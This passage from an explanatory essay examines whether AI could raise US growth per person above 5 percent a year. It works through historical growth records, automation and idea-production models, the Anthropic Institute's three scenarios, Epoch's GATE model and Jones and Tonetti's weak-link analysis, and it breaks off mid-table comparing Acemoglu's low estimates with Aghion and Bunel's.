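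Davidson uses the curve, without taking it literally, to argue that growth has changed greatly before, and he offers a reason why it then stopped accelerating. For most of history, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and new ideas raised output again. Around 1880, families in the richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose, which broke the loop. On this account, growth settles at 2 percent when an economy's ideas have to come from a slowly growing number of people. For the near future, Davidson still gives more weight to the steady trend because the data behind it are newer and better.

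The economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed the report, agrees that growth accelerated, and his argument doesn't rely on ancient statistics. American income per person is now about 100 times the level at which people would starve. At a steady 2 percent growth a year, it would have been about five times that level 150 years ago and would have been at starvation level roughly 80 years earlier, around 1790. Since people were alive long before then, growth must once have been much slower.

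Jones rejects the step from 3 percent growth to 30. Davidson had argued that growth rose tenfold once, from 0.3 to 3 percent, so another tenfold rise has a precedent. Jones replies that the ratio depends entirely on the starting figure. If ancient growth was 0.03 percent, it rose a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. Whichever figure is right, growth rose by about 3 percentage points, so the historical precedent is for a gain of that size.

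Davidson answers by imagining two economists in 1600 discussing whether growth could ever reach 3 percent. One says growth has already risen tenfold, from 0.03 to 0.3 percent, so they shouldn't rule out another tenfold rise. The other says history only supports a gain of about 0.3 percentage points, and that 3 percent would mean doubling the economy every 25 years, which is absurd. The second economist uses the same reasoning as Jones and turns out to be wrong. Davidson presents this as a reason to keep an open mind about 30 percent growth. It is a good reason, but it does not show that 30 percent is likely.

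For a threshold of 5 percent, though, the two men hardly disagree. Growth per person is about 2 percent a year now, and Jones accepts that there is a precedent for adding 3 points, which would bring it to 5. His other objections are also weaker at 5 percent. At 30 percent, productivity would double about every two and a half years, and he doubts that firms could replace their equipment that fast or that governments could withstand the protests of people whose skills had become worthless. At 5 percent, it would double about every 14 years, as it has in several Asian countries.

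We cannot use the long record to predict when growth will accelerate again. The one well-documented acceleration took generations. For growth to reach 5 percent by the 2030s, AI would have to produce a rise of the same size in about ten years.

### Whether AI is the same kind of thing

All these comparisons assume that AI is the same kind of technology as electricity and the car, but *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) suggests that it may not be. Electric motors replaced steam engines, and tractors replaced horses and some farm workers, but people then moved to jobs that machines could not do. AI that could do nearly any job would substitute for human labour in general, and firms could spend money to produce more of it.

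The theory of growth that Erdil and Besiroglu prefer also explains the baseline of 3 percent. Under this theory, new ideas come from people and get harder to find, so in the long run output cannot grow much faster than the fastest rate at which the population has ever grown, about 3 percent a year. If the theory is right, the historical ceiling came from the number of human beings and would not apply to an economy that could build its own workers. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and warn against high confidence in that estimate.

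Ramani and Wang take the opposite view in The Gradient. They quote economists who treat AI as the latest stage of automation that has gone on for at least 200 years, from the spinning jenny to the computer chip. They add that the steam engine was also a general-purpose technology. A nineteenth-century industrialist who saw coal produce every kind of motion might well have expected growth without limit.

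The steam engine gives reason for caution about AI's effect on growth, but it isn't a close parallel to a machine that can do almost all human work. No such machine has ever existed, so the growth record doesn't include the effects of one. The record does apply to AI that does many tasks very well and leaves the rest to people, as every earlier technology did. The effect of such AI on growth depends largely on whether the remaining tasks act as weak links, limiting output however good the machines become.

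### The computer as a second test

Among earlier technologies, the computer most resembles AI. It spread to nearly every industry, kept improving for decades and helped researchers in almost every field. It also rapidly became cheaper. Charles Jones notes that the computing power on an ordinary desk is now roughly 100 million times that of the best machines of the early 1970s.

Output per hour responded to computers late and only briefly. On Gordon's figures, it grew by 1.50 percent a year in 1970–1996 and 2.38 percent in 1996–2006, then slowed to 0.93 percent. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, puts growth in business output per hour at roughly 3 percent at the height of the boom. The extra 0.88 percentage points a year left output per hour about 9 percent higher after ten years than the old trend would have. Raising growth per person from 2 to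 5 percent a year would take a lasting boost more than three times as large.

Gordon thinks the boom ended because computers had finished changing how offices worked. Typists no longer retyped whole documents, searchable catalogues had replaced drawers of file cards, and spreadsheets did in a moment what clerks had done on mechanical calculators. Most of these changes were over by 2006. Mines, building sites, power stations, schools and hospitals had changed much less. Invention continued, and the number of patents issued in the United States rose by 28 percent between 2006 and 2016 while productivity growth collapsed. Counts of inventions and measures of how fast a technology is improving were bad guides to growth.

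Western Europe and East Asia had the same computers, yet their productivity growth kept slowing throughout the American boom. Gordon says the reasons are not well understood. Nobody can observe how slow American growth would have been after 1970 without computers, so their total contribution may have been larger than the ten good years suggest.

People who expect more from AI reply that computers were narrow. A spreadsheet does sums, but a person has to decide which sums to do and how to interpret the answers, whereas AI can increasingly do that part too. Frey, the economist whose job forecasts Gordon had mocked, also thinks AI automates something fundamentally different from what the personal computer and the internet did. But he believes it creates a bottleneck that those tools largely avoided, and he says we would be fortunate if it matched even the short-lived computer boom.

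The history of computing is therefore strong evidence against forecasts that infer rapid growth directly from rapid technical progress. An economist who had known in 1970 how cheap computing would become, and had predicted growth from that alone, would have been badly wrong. This history is weaker evidence against forecasts that depend on machines replacing workers in most jobs, because computers never did that.

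### How low the starting probability should be

A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace can turn the historical record into a rough probability. If something has not happened in *n* trials, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it happens in the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2). Leaving aside the recovery from the Depression, growth per person in the United States has not averaged 5 percent in any of the roughly fifteen decades since the 1870s. That makes the chance for the next decade 1 in 17, or about 6 percent.

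If we count technologies instead of decades, steam, the 1920–1970 wave and computers are three trials without a success. That puts the chance for the next great technology at 20 percent, compared with 6 percent when counting decades. Neither figure is very reliable, because successive decades are not independent and three technologies are a very small sample. Both figures are low but not negligible, and they differ only because one treats AI as another technology and the other treats it as part of another decade.

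Economists have been more confident than this when asked directly. In the most thorough survey of growth forecasts to the end of the century that Davidson could find, every expert was 90 percent sure that growth per person would average less than 5 percent. However, averaging 5 percent over some eighty years is much harder than doing so over a single decade. The organisers had also shown the experts growth figures for the twentieth century but nothing about AI, and the experts rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10.

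Anyone who forecasts 5 percent growth therefore has a lot to prove, but the argument from the wave cannot show that the forecast is wrong. Standard growth theory allows growth of 10 percent or more, as Moll and Imas stress before explaining why they expect less. Further progress of the kind computers made, such as cheaper chips and better programs, should not change the starting probability much, because growth was about 2 percent during fifty years of such progress. A lasting rise in TFP growth towards 3.6 percent would be stronger evidence, and so would a rise in capital's share of income while machines took over whole jobs and output accelerated.

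## How AI could push growth above 5 percent

In an economy that works much as it does now, TFP has to grow by about 3.6 percent a year for output per person to grow by 5 percent. Economists have modelled two ways AI could raise growth. Machines could take over so much work that output depends less on the number of workers, or AI could do research and make new ideas arrive faster.

### Machines that help workers and machines that replace them

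Most growth models build on one by the economist Robert Solow. It uses the production function from growth accounting, here without the term for skills:

Y = M × K^*a* × H^(1 − *a*)

Solow added a rule for how capital builds up. Each year the country invests a share *s* of its output, and a share *d* of its buildings and machines wears out:

growth of capital = *s* × Y/K − *d*

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts the American capital stock at 3.5 times yearly output and depreciation at 5 percent a year. With those figures, a country that invests 24.5 percent of its output increases its capital by 24.5/3.5 − 5, or 2 percent, each year. If output also grows by 2 percent, capital stays at 3.5 times output.

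Now suppose the country doubles its investment to 49 percent of output. Capital growth jumps from 2 to 9 percent a year and, with a capital share of 0.3, output growth rises to 4.1 percent. But capital is now growing faster than output, so Y/K falls, and investing 49 percent of output adds proportionally less to the capital stock each year. After ten years output growth is down to 2.9 percent, and it eventually returns to 2 percent, leaving the country about 35 percent richer than it would have been. Growth slows because capital has diminishing returns. A clerk's first computer helps a great deal, a second helps much less, and a tenth adds nothing.

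Diminishing returns weaken when the computer can do the clerk's job, because another computer is then another clerk. If machines could do all work, the exponent on capital would be 1 and labour would drop out:

Y = M × K

growth of capital = *s* × M − *d*

Nothing on the right-hand side now shrinks as capital accumulates, so a rise in investment or productivity raises the growth rate permanently. But with the figures above, full automation alone still leaves growth at 2 percent a year. Investing 49 percent of output would keep growth at 9 percent a year. Total growth of 5.3 percent, or about 5 percent per person, would require investing 36 percent of output, or machines that yielded nearly 50 percent more per dollar.

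Economists call this the AK model, after the usual letters for technology and capital, and many of them distrust it. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a critique from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, calls the model notorious for its "knife-edge" conditions. Growth eventually fades if the exponent is slightly below 1, and output accelerates toward infinity if it is slightly above 1.

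That is a good objection to using the model for the distant future, but a weaker objection to using it over ten years. With an exponent of 0.9, doubling investment would raise growth to 8.3 percent at first, and growth would still be 7.5 percent a decade later.

### Automating 2 percent of tasks a year

Between today's economy and full automation are economies in which machines do some tasks and people do the rest. Let *b* be the share of tasks that machines do, measured by how much people spend on them. In the simplest version of such a model, *b* takes the place of capital's exponent, and growth per person has three parts:

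growth of output per person = other TFP growth + cost saving × share of tasks newly automated + *b* × growth of capital per person

Suppose other TFP growth is 1 percent a year, and each year firms automate another 2 percent of the economy's tasks, cutting the cost of each by 39 percent. The formula uses natural logarithms, in which a 39 percent cut is about 0.5, so automation adds 0.5 × 2, or 1 percentage point, to annual TFP growth. If capital per person grows as fast as output per person, both grow by 2/(1 − *b*) percent a year while automation continues and 1/(1 − *b*) percent if it stops.

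| Share of tasks that machines do | Growth per person while automation continues | Growth per person if automation stops | Investment needed while it continues, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.3% | 1.7% | 30% |
| 50% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 33% |
| 60% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 36% |
| 70% | 6.7% | 3.3% | 42% |
| 80% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 54% |

An economy that starts at 40 percent reaches 60 percent after ten years, and growth then passes 5 percent. Growth would average only about 4 percent over that first decade, too low to count as sustained growth above 5 percent, but nearly 7 percent over the next.

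At 60 percent automation, total factor productivity (TFP) contributes only 2 of the 5 percentage points of growth, 1 from automation and 1 from everything else. Capital contributes the other 3.

For AI to push growth above 5 percent, machines must keep improving so that each year's new tasks bring cost savings as large as the last year's. Investment must also rise from about a quarter of GDP to more than a third. The return on capital would rise from about 6 percent a year to 12 percent after wear and tear, which would encourage this investment, but Americans have never invested that much of their income in peacetime.

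The example also sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily one task can replace another, at 1. At this value, people spend the same share of their money on each task however cheap some become. If the elasticity is below 1, spending shifts towards the tasks machines cannot do, and growth is slower than in the table.

### What a machine worker would have to cost

How much growth full automation would bring depends mostly on the price of a machine worker. Erdil and Besiroglu work this out in a model with no new ideas at all, in which a country divides its investment between ordinary capital and AI systems that can each do one person's job. With labour's exponent at 0.7, they find that output grows by more than 30 percent a year if:

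cost of a machine worker ≤ *s*^(10/7) × 150,000 dollars

At an investment rate of 20 percent, the cost limit is about 15,000 dollars. They then estimate the actual cost by comparing chips with the human brain. At the prices they used, a dollar's worth of hardware performed about 2 × 10^18 calculations a year. The researcher Joseph Carlsmith's best guess is that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second, or 3 × 10^22 a year. Matching that would take about 15,000 dollars of hardware, so an economy that invested 20 percent of its output would just reach explosive growth. Long delays between investing and getting the new workers lower the result only slightly.

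Growth of 5 percent per person is a much easier target. By the same formula, a machine worker could cost up to about 70,000 dollars if equipment wears out at 5 percent a year. AI chips become obsolete faster than factory buildings, which would lower that limit.

The estimate depends on AI software using computing power as efficiently as the brain does. If software needed ten times as many calculations to do the same work, a machine worker would cost 150,000 dollars, and explosive growth would require the country to invest all of its output. The comparison with the brain also covers only the cost of thinking, and leaves out the cost of the body a machine would need to replace a nurse or a roofer.

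Machine workers could also get cheaper. Erdil and Besiroglu describe a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson in which output grows by 4.3 percent a year before machines can do most jobs and by about 40 percent a year afterwards. The later growth is that fast because it follows the rate at which computers improve, so Hanson's result depends on that rate continuing. The 15,000-dollar calculation, by contrast, holds hardware prices constant.

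### How research becomes growth

Both models of automation above treat TFP as given. To explain where it comes from, economists write an equation for the production of ideas. With R for research effort, a simple version is:

growth of TFP = *c* × R^*p* / M^*h*

The constant *c* only sets the scale. The exponent *p* measures how much research output rises with research effort. It is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles the flow of ideas, and less than 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent *h* measures how much harder ideas become to find as people use up the easier ones. Because M is in the denominator, each rise in TFP increases the research effort needed for the next.

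TFP growth stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which requires:

growth of TFP = (*p*/*h*) × growth of research effort

The standard estimates come from a 2020 study by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and co-authors. With *p* set at 1, they estimate *h* at 3.1, so *p*/*h* is about 0.32. For TFP to grow by 1 percent a year, research effort must then grow by 3.1 percent a year, which Korinek and colleagues say is in line with the record since the Second World War. The think tank's critique quotes the same study's finding that research productivity halves every 13 years. The equation gives that rate when TFP grows by about 1.7 percent a year.

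The equation implies that, without AI, TFP growth would eventually fall to about 0.1 percent a year if the number of researchers grew only as fast as the American population, at 0.3 percent a year. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson gives a probability of about 75 percent that models of this kind correctly explain recent steady growth, so he considers stagnation this century highly plausible.

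To sustain TFP growth of 3.6 percent, research effort would have to grow by about 11 percent a year, doubling every six and a half years. A country could build chips at that rate, but it could not train people that fast for long.

A single large jump in research would also be enough for a decade. If AI made all research effort 5.6 times as large overnight, TFP growth would jump to 5.6 percent a year, then decline to about 2.5 percent by the tenth year as ideas got harder to find. It would average 3.6 percent over the ten years. If *p* is below 1, as it might be when thousands of copies of the same AI pursue similar ideas, the jump would have to be larger.

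The condition that AI automate all research is hard to meet, since a drug trial or a test of a new alloy needs more than a clever researcher. AI companies are automating their own research first. According to the abstract of *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them and are on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years. The abstract describes the evidence that this could set off a rapid acceleration as preliminary.

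Faster AI research could raise TFP in the rest of the economy, including farming and construction, only indirectly, through better AI that takes over more tasks and helps with other kinds of research. AI progress could therefore speed up well before any acceleration in GDP.

### When growth feeds on itself

A jump in research raises growth temporarily. Growth keeps accelerating only if the extra output pays for more research and machines, and these return more than was spent on them.

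Suppose output rises by 10 percent and the country uses the gain to expand its capital and its research by 10 percent each. With *b* again as capital's exponent, the extra capital raises output by about *b* × 10 percent. The extra research eventually raises TFP, and therefore output, by another 0.32 × 10 percent. If *b* is 0.4, as in an economy where people still do most of the work, the first 10 percent leads to another 7.2 percent, then 5.2 percent, and the process dies out. If *b* is 0.8, it leads to 11.2 percent, then 12.5 percent, and growth accelerates. The dividing line is:

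*p*/*h* + *b* > 1

With Bloom's estimate, *b* has to exceed 0.68 for growth to accelerate. Erdil and Besiroglu derive this condition for an economy in which machines do all the work, and they use it to argue that *b* doesn't have to be exactly 1. Under the same condition, the tipping point in the example with tasks would be 68 percent automation, provided that machines could also do the research.

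The condition shows whether growth would accelerate, but not how quickly. In an economy that barely meets it, growth would accelerate very slowly, because extra research takes decades to have its full effect. Such an economy could grow by less than 5 percent a year for a long time. Growth could also exceed 5 percent for a decade in an economy that doesn't meet the condition, while firms were automating quickly.

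The Foundation for American Innovation expects the figure of 0.32 to fall towards zero as AI researchers multiply, unless there is a major technological breakthrough. If it fell to 0.1, *b* would have to exceed 0.9. The Foundation also argues that ideas do not always carry over between industries. For example, a better way to make pizza may not improve how hamburgers are made. Bloom's estimate comes from a period when research effort grew by a few percent a year. Nobody knows whether it would hold if effort rose tenfold in five years, which is a more serious problem than the knife-edge.

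The critique also cites the economist Thomas Philippon, who finds that TFP grows by roughly equal amounts each year instead of by equal percentages. In his American data, the yearly amount has changed only once in 130 years, around 1930, after factories and homes had widely adopted electricity. If AI had a similar effect, that amount would rise once, and the percentage growth rate would then slowly decline. The critique still forecasts a speed-up that "could be quite dramatic" and rejects only sustained growth of 30 percent.

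### Three scenarios from the Anthropic Institute

In September 2026, the Anthropic Institute published the most detailed recent model of automation, by Korinek and colleagues. The institute is part of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an online tool based on the paper, credits the model to the company's Economics team. Anton Korinek leads Anthropic's economic studies of transformative AI, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026). The company has an obvious interest in people believing that AI is powerful, but the paper sets out its equations and assumptions in full, so readers can change any number they doubt.

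In the model, AI affects only cognitive jobs (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ 62 percent of American workers. AI either helps a worker do a task or replaces the worker, and displaced workers have to look for jobs elsewhere. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so the tasks people still do limit the gains from AI.

The three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026. AI could then affect 14 percent of the economy's work, and people used it in a tenth of that work, or about 1.4 percent of all tasks. Everything after that date is an assumption. The paper attaches no probabilities to the scenarios and says they are not predictions.

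| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on each task | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
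| Growth per person | 2.1% | 5.1% | 15.1% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, GDP in the model grows by 2 percent a year and labour receives 60 percent of income. The modest scenario adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In the middle scenario, GDP grows by 5.4 percent a year. Subtracting population growth of 0.3 percent leaves about 5.1 percent per person, just above the 5 percent threshold. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15.4 percent a year.

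The paper's approximate formulas split the middle scenario's 8.3 percent gain in GDP into four parts. AI does 12 percent of the work and improves each task by 0.45 in logarithms, which adds 5.4 percent (0.12 × 0.45). Machines also take over 6.8 percent of labour's tasks, after allowing for new tasks that people do instead, and firms buy extra capital to perform them, which adds another 6.8 percent. Spending shifts towards the work that AI has not taken over, which subtracts 2.0 percent, and capital becomes more expensive, which subtracts 1.5 percent. The total is about 9 percent. The paper's exact calculation, which also allows for unemployment, gives 8.3 percent.

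Capital is therefore as important as better technology. In the middle scenario, TFP grows by only 2.3 percent a year in 2030, far below the 3.6 percent that today's economy would need for 5 percent growth. Extra capital accounts for most of the rest of the growth in that scenario.

The result also depends on how readily investors provide that capital. In the main version, a 1 percent rise in what firms pay to use capital increases its supply by 3 percent. If supply rose by only 1 percent, GDP in 2030 in the middle scenario would be 6.4 percent above its path without AI instead of 8.3 percent. If growth fell in proportion, it would be about 4.6 percent, below the 5 percent threshold. Growth in the extreme scenario would exceed 5 percent under either assumption, and GDP would gain between 21 and 43 percent across the range of assumptions the paper tests.

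### What happens after 2030

The 5.4 percent is growth in a single year. Total GDP growth in the middle scenario averages only 3.3 percent a year from 2024 to 2030. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030, largely because they leave out robots, so they don't show whether the faster growth would last.

Their equations allow a rough extension to 2035. The share of work that AI can affect and the share that people do with it both follow S-shaped curves, which rise slowly, then quickly, then level off. If the middle scenario's curves continued, AI would do about 46 percent of all work by 2035, up from 12 percent in 2030. If we leave out the delays in moving workers between jobs, total GDP would grow by about 8 percent a year from 2030 to 2035, and by about 6 percent a year from 2025 to 2035. The middle scenario would then meet the test of 5 percent growth per person for ten years.

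This extension is a weak forecast because the gains from spreading AI further would stop once AI did nearly all cognitive work. The curves also assume very fast adoption. In the middle scenario, people go from using AI on 10 percent of the work it can affect to 40 percent in three and a half years. Electric motors took about twenty years to go from under 5 percent of factory power to 53 percent. Korinek himself told NPR that AI will have no economic impact if nobody uses it.

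### Why automated research adds so little in these scenarios

AI-driven research hardly affects growth in the Anthropic Institute's model, a result the authors call surprising. Even in the extreme scenario, faster research raises the stock of ideas only 0.6 percent above its normal path by 2030.

In the model, the country spends a fixed share of GDP on research, so when AI raises GDP by a third, research effort also rises by a third. A permanent rise of that size would eventually increase the stock of ideas by about 10 percent, but this would take decades. For total factor productivity (TFP) to grow by 3.6 percent a year for a decade, research effort would have to rise to 5.6 times its normal level.

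The disagreement about automated research is mostly over whether AI would expand research effort by a third or several-fold. The paper's assumption of a third makes sense if laboratories, materials and trials remain the main costs. A several-fold rise is more likely where research consists mainly of thinking and computing, because an AI company could run many copies of one good AI researcher.

Korinek and colleagues say their estimate for research is probably a lower bound. They assume how AI will improve, so better research in their model never makes AI better at automating work. Their scenarios leave out the feedback that lets automated research produce explosive growth in another paper, which Korinek wrote with Tom Davidson and two others.

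### GATE and the odds of explosive growth

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, built that kind of feedback into a model called *GATE* (2025). GATE is an integrated assessment model, a type also used in climate economics, which links a model of the economy to a model of something outside it. It combines a model of AI development based on computing power, a framework for how AI automates work, and a growth model in which ideas get harder to find. Investors decide how much to spend, and expanding quickly adds to their costs.

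In GATE, AI progress depends on investment, whereas the Anthropic Institute's scenarios set the pace in advance. More investment buys more computing power, which leads to more capable AI and more automation, and the extra output can pay for further investment. The most important assumption is therefore how much automation a given amount of computing power makes possible. Nobody has measured this for work that AI cannot yet do. GATE has no single growth forecast because users can change its settings to explore different scenarios. Korinek and colleagues group it with the studies of rapid acceleration that they compare with their extreme scenario.

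Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly even. Their estimate covers both the chance that AI learns to do most human work and the chance that growth then explodes, so they must think the second step is more likely than not once the first has happened. They describe Davidson's estimate as 30 percent if someone develops sufficiently advanced AI. Davidson is therefore considerably more doubtful about the second step than a comparison of 50 with 30 percent suggests.

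The even odds come from weighing three arguments for explosive growth against nine objections, several of them about bottlenecks such as regulation, energy and land. One argument is that more output leads to more ideas, which raise output further. Another is that a machine workforce would grow rapidly. The third is that automating a large share of work within a few years would raise output steeply, even if growth later returned to normal. This third argument requires the least for a decade of growth above 5 percent, because it doesn't depend on self-sustaining growth or on machines that can do every job. But it does require firms to adopt AI, and investors to pay for it, much faster than they did with electric motors.

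## What could keep growth below 5 percent

When machines take over part of the economy's work, total output rises only as far as the rest of the work allows. If software read every scan in a hospital within a second, the number of patients the hospital could treat would still depend on its nurses, surgeons and beds. A weak link is a task that is hard to automate and hard to do without. The idea comes from a model by the economist Michael Kremer. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger partly inspired the model, according to Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist. The shuttle exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made some rubber seals brittle.

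### Making half of all tasks free

Suppose half of all spending goes on tasks that AI can do and half on tasks that only people can do. Call the amounts of work A and B, and let both start at 1. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, total output Y follows from:

1/Y = 0.5/A + 0.5/B

Output starts at 1. If AI multiplies A by ten and B stays the same, the right-hand side becomes 0.05 + 0.5, and output rises to 1.82. Multiplying A by a hundred raises output to 1.98. If AI did its half of the tasks at no cost and in any quantity, the term 0.5/A would vanish and output would only double, to exactly 2. A tenfold improvement already brings most of that gain.

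If AI doubled output per person over 15 years, it would add about 4.7 percentage points a year to growth. Over 40 years, the same doubling would add about 1.7. If the rest of the economy kept adding 2 percentage points a year, growth would be almost 7 percent in the fast case and less than 4 percent in the slow one. The same technology could therefore raise growth above 5 percent or leave it below, depending on how fast it spread.

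Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give the general formula. With *s* for the share of spending on tasks that become free and σ for the elasticity of substitution, output rises by a factor of:

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

This formula holds all other inputs fixed. But if AI does half the work for free, the people and equipment that used to do it can move to other tasks. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans describes a lawyer who no longer has to review routine documents and so has more time to understand the client's aims and test a strategy. If all the displaced workers and equipment moved to the remaining tasks and were equally productive there, B would double as well and output would rise fourfold. The exponent in the formula would then be 1/(1 − σ).

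The table shows, for different elasticities, how many percentage points would be added to yearly growth over 15 years if half of all tasks became free.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output if nothing moves | Points a year | Output if everything moves | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 4.7 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 5.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 6.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 9.7 |
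| 0.75 | 8.0 | 14.9 | 16.0 | 20.3 |

At an elasticity of 1 or more, free tasks would raise output without limit.

To lift growth from 2 to 5 percent for ten years, AI would have to leave output about 34 percent higher than it would be otherwise. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, AI would have to make 49 percent of tasks free if workers can't move to the remaining tasks, or 18 percent if they can move freely. How easily workers can change tasks matters about as much as the elasticity.

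The true figure is probably between the two columns. Jones and Tonetti consider an AI that does all cognitive work for free, and they assume this work now earns a third of GDP. At an elasticity of 0.3, GDP would rise by about 19 percent. In the same model, it would rise by about 48 percent if the displaced workers doubled the workforce in the remaining human jobs and were equally good at them, even with no new equipment. Spread over 15 years, these gains would add 1.2 and 2.7 percentage points to annual growth. New equipment for the larger workforce would raise the second figure, but the displaced workers' inexperience in their new jobs would lower it.

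### What computers show about weak links

American output per person has less than tripled since the early 1970s, despite the 100-million-fold rise in computing power. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, attributes the difference to weak links. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

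This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because computers account for only about 3 to 4 percent of business income. Even with no bottlenecks (an elasticity of 1), a 100-million-fold increase in an input with a 3.5 percent share would raise output only about 1.9-fold. Any technology that does a small part of the economy's work would have a similarly limited effect on output, but AI could do a much larger part.

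The share of income that computers earn is better evidence. According to Jones and Tonetti, it rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the late-1990s boom and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, although computing power kept growing. Cheaper computing would have left the share unchanged if the elasticity were 1, and would have raised the share if the elasticity were higher. The fall suggests that the elasticity is below 1, as the weak-link argument requires.

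The evidence does not show how far below 1 the elasticity of substitution between tasks lies. This elasticity measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, while the Anthropic Institute's scenarios use 0.5. The estimates that Jones and Tonetti cite run from about 0.3 to 0.7, but they measure how easily capital as a whole replaces labour as a whole. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as upper limits on the elasticity between tasks, because part of that substitution comes from firms handing more tasks to machines.

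### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti also tried to measure how much automation contributed to past growth. Their data cover American private business from 1950 to 2023, farming from 1950 to 2021, and four other industries from 1987 to 2017. They split TFP growth as follows:

TFP growth = general gains + capital's share of income × (yearly improvement of machines − yearly improvement of people)

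General gains include people getting better at each task and anything else that helps machines and people equally. To separate these gains from automation, Jones and Tonetti needed to know what share of tasks machines did in each decade. Official statistics don't record this, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 or more essential tasks for each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one.

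According to the answers, the automated share of tasks in private business was 33 percent in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. This means firms automated about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did each year. Automation lets the same number of workers concentrate on fewer tasks. At an elasticity of 0.3, this raises labour's effective productivity by 1.7/0.7, or about 2.4 percent a year. The measured rise was 2.3 percent, which leaves −0.1 percent for general gains.

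TFP in private business grew by 1.2 percent a year, and machines must have contributed about 1.3 percentage points to this growth. Capital earned 35 percent of income on average, so machines must have improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. The calculation gives a minimum because it assumes firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first.

How much of this growth was due to automation depends on what counts as automation. Switching a task from a person to a machine adds nothing at first, because firms switch when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving while the person does not. Jones and Tonetti therefore consider a case in which machines improved just as fast but never took over any task that people still did in 1950. They find that private business would have lost at least 87 percent of its TFP growth. Machines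 would have become extremely good at a fixed list of tasks, and nearly all income would have gone to the people doing everything else.

The estimate that automation accounts for 87 percent of past growth is fragile. In a talk a month earlier, summarised in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Jones and Tonetti put the share at around half. At an elasticity of 0.1, it falls from 87 to 57 percent. If firms automated tasks only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the advantage of machines over people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and stopping automation in 1950 would have made almost no difference. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic". Until someone checks it against factory and office records, it only weakly supports any exact figure.

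### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti then built a model of future growth in which research produces ideas, the ideas improve machines faster than they improve people, and better machines take over more tasks. Output rises, and a fixed share of it pays for more research. The same feedback leads to explosive growth in other models, but this model uses an elasticity of 0.3.

In the first simulation, AI continues the historical pattern, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth in income per person rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would have been with steady growth. The feedback is too weak for an explosion. Growth would eventually approach 19 percent a year, but only after a very long transition.

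In the other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some of the essential tasks. If 3 percent of tasks always needed a person, growth would eventually fall to 0.5 percent a year, the assumed rate at which people improve.

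These figures are also unsettled. In slides for a May 2026 talk, also called *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones raised the fast path to 4.7, 7.3 and 13.0 percent. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post that criticises the study, gives the elasticity in the later version as 0.2. Projected growth rose even though the bottlenecks became tighter, so other changes to the model must have had a larger effect.

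In the paper's fast simulation, growth per person is well above 5 percent within a decade, although according to its subtitle weak links "tame" the growth explosion. The simulation begins around 2020, and actual growth per person was about 2 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, so the real economy is not on that path. Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes and expect something in between. For growth to exceed 5 percent, machines for nursing, building and teaching would have to improve roughly as fast as computer chips.

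### Why the lowest estimates are so low

Other economists start from what AI can do now and estimate how much money it would save. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the formula that the economist Daron Acemoglu used in 2024, and that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used in the same year:

TFP gain = share of GDP in tasks AI can affect × share of those tasks worth automating × cost saving × labour's share of value added

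| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
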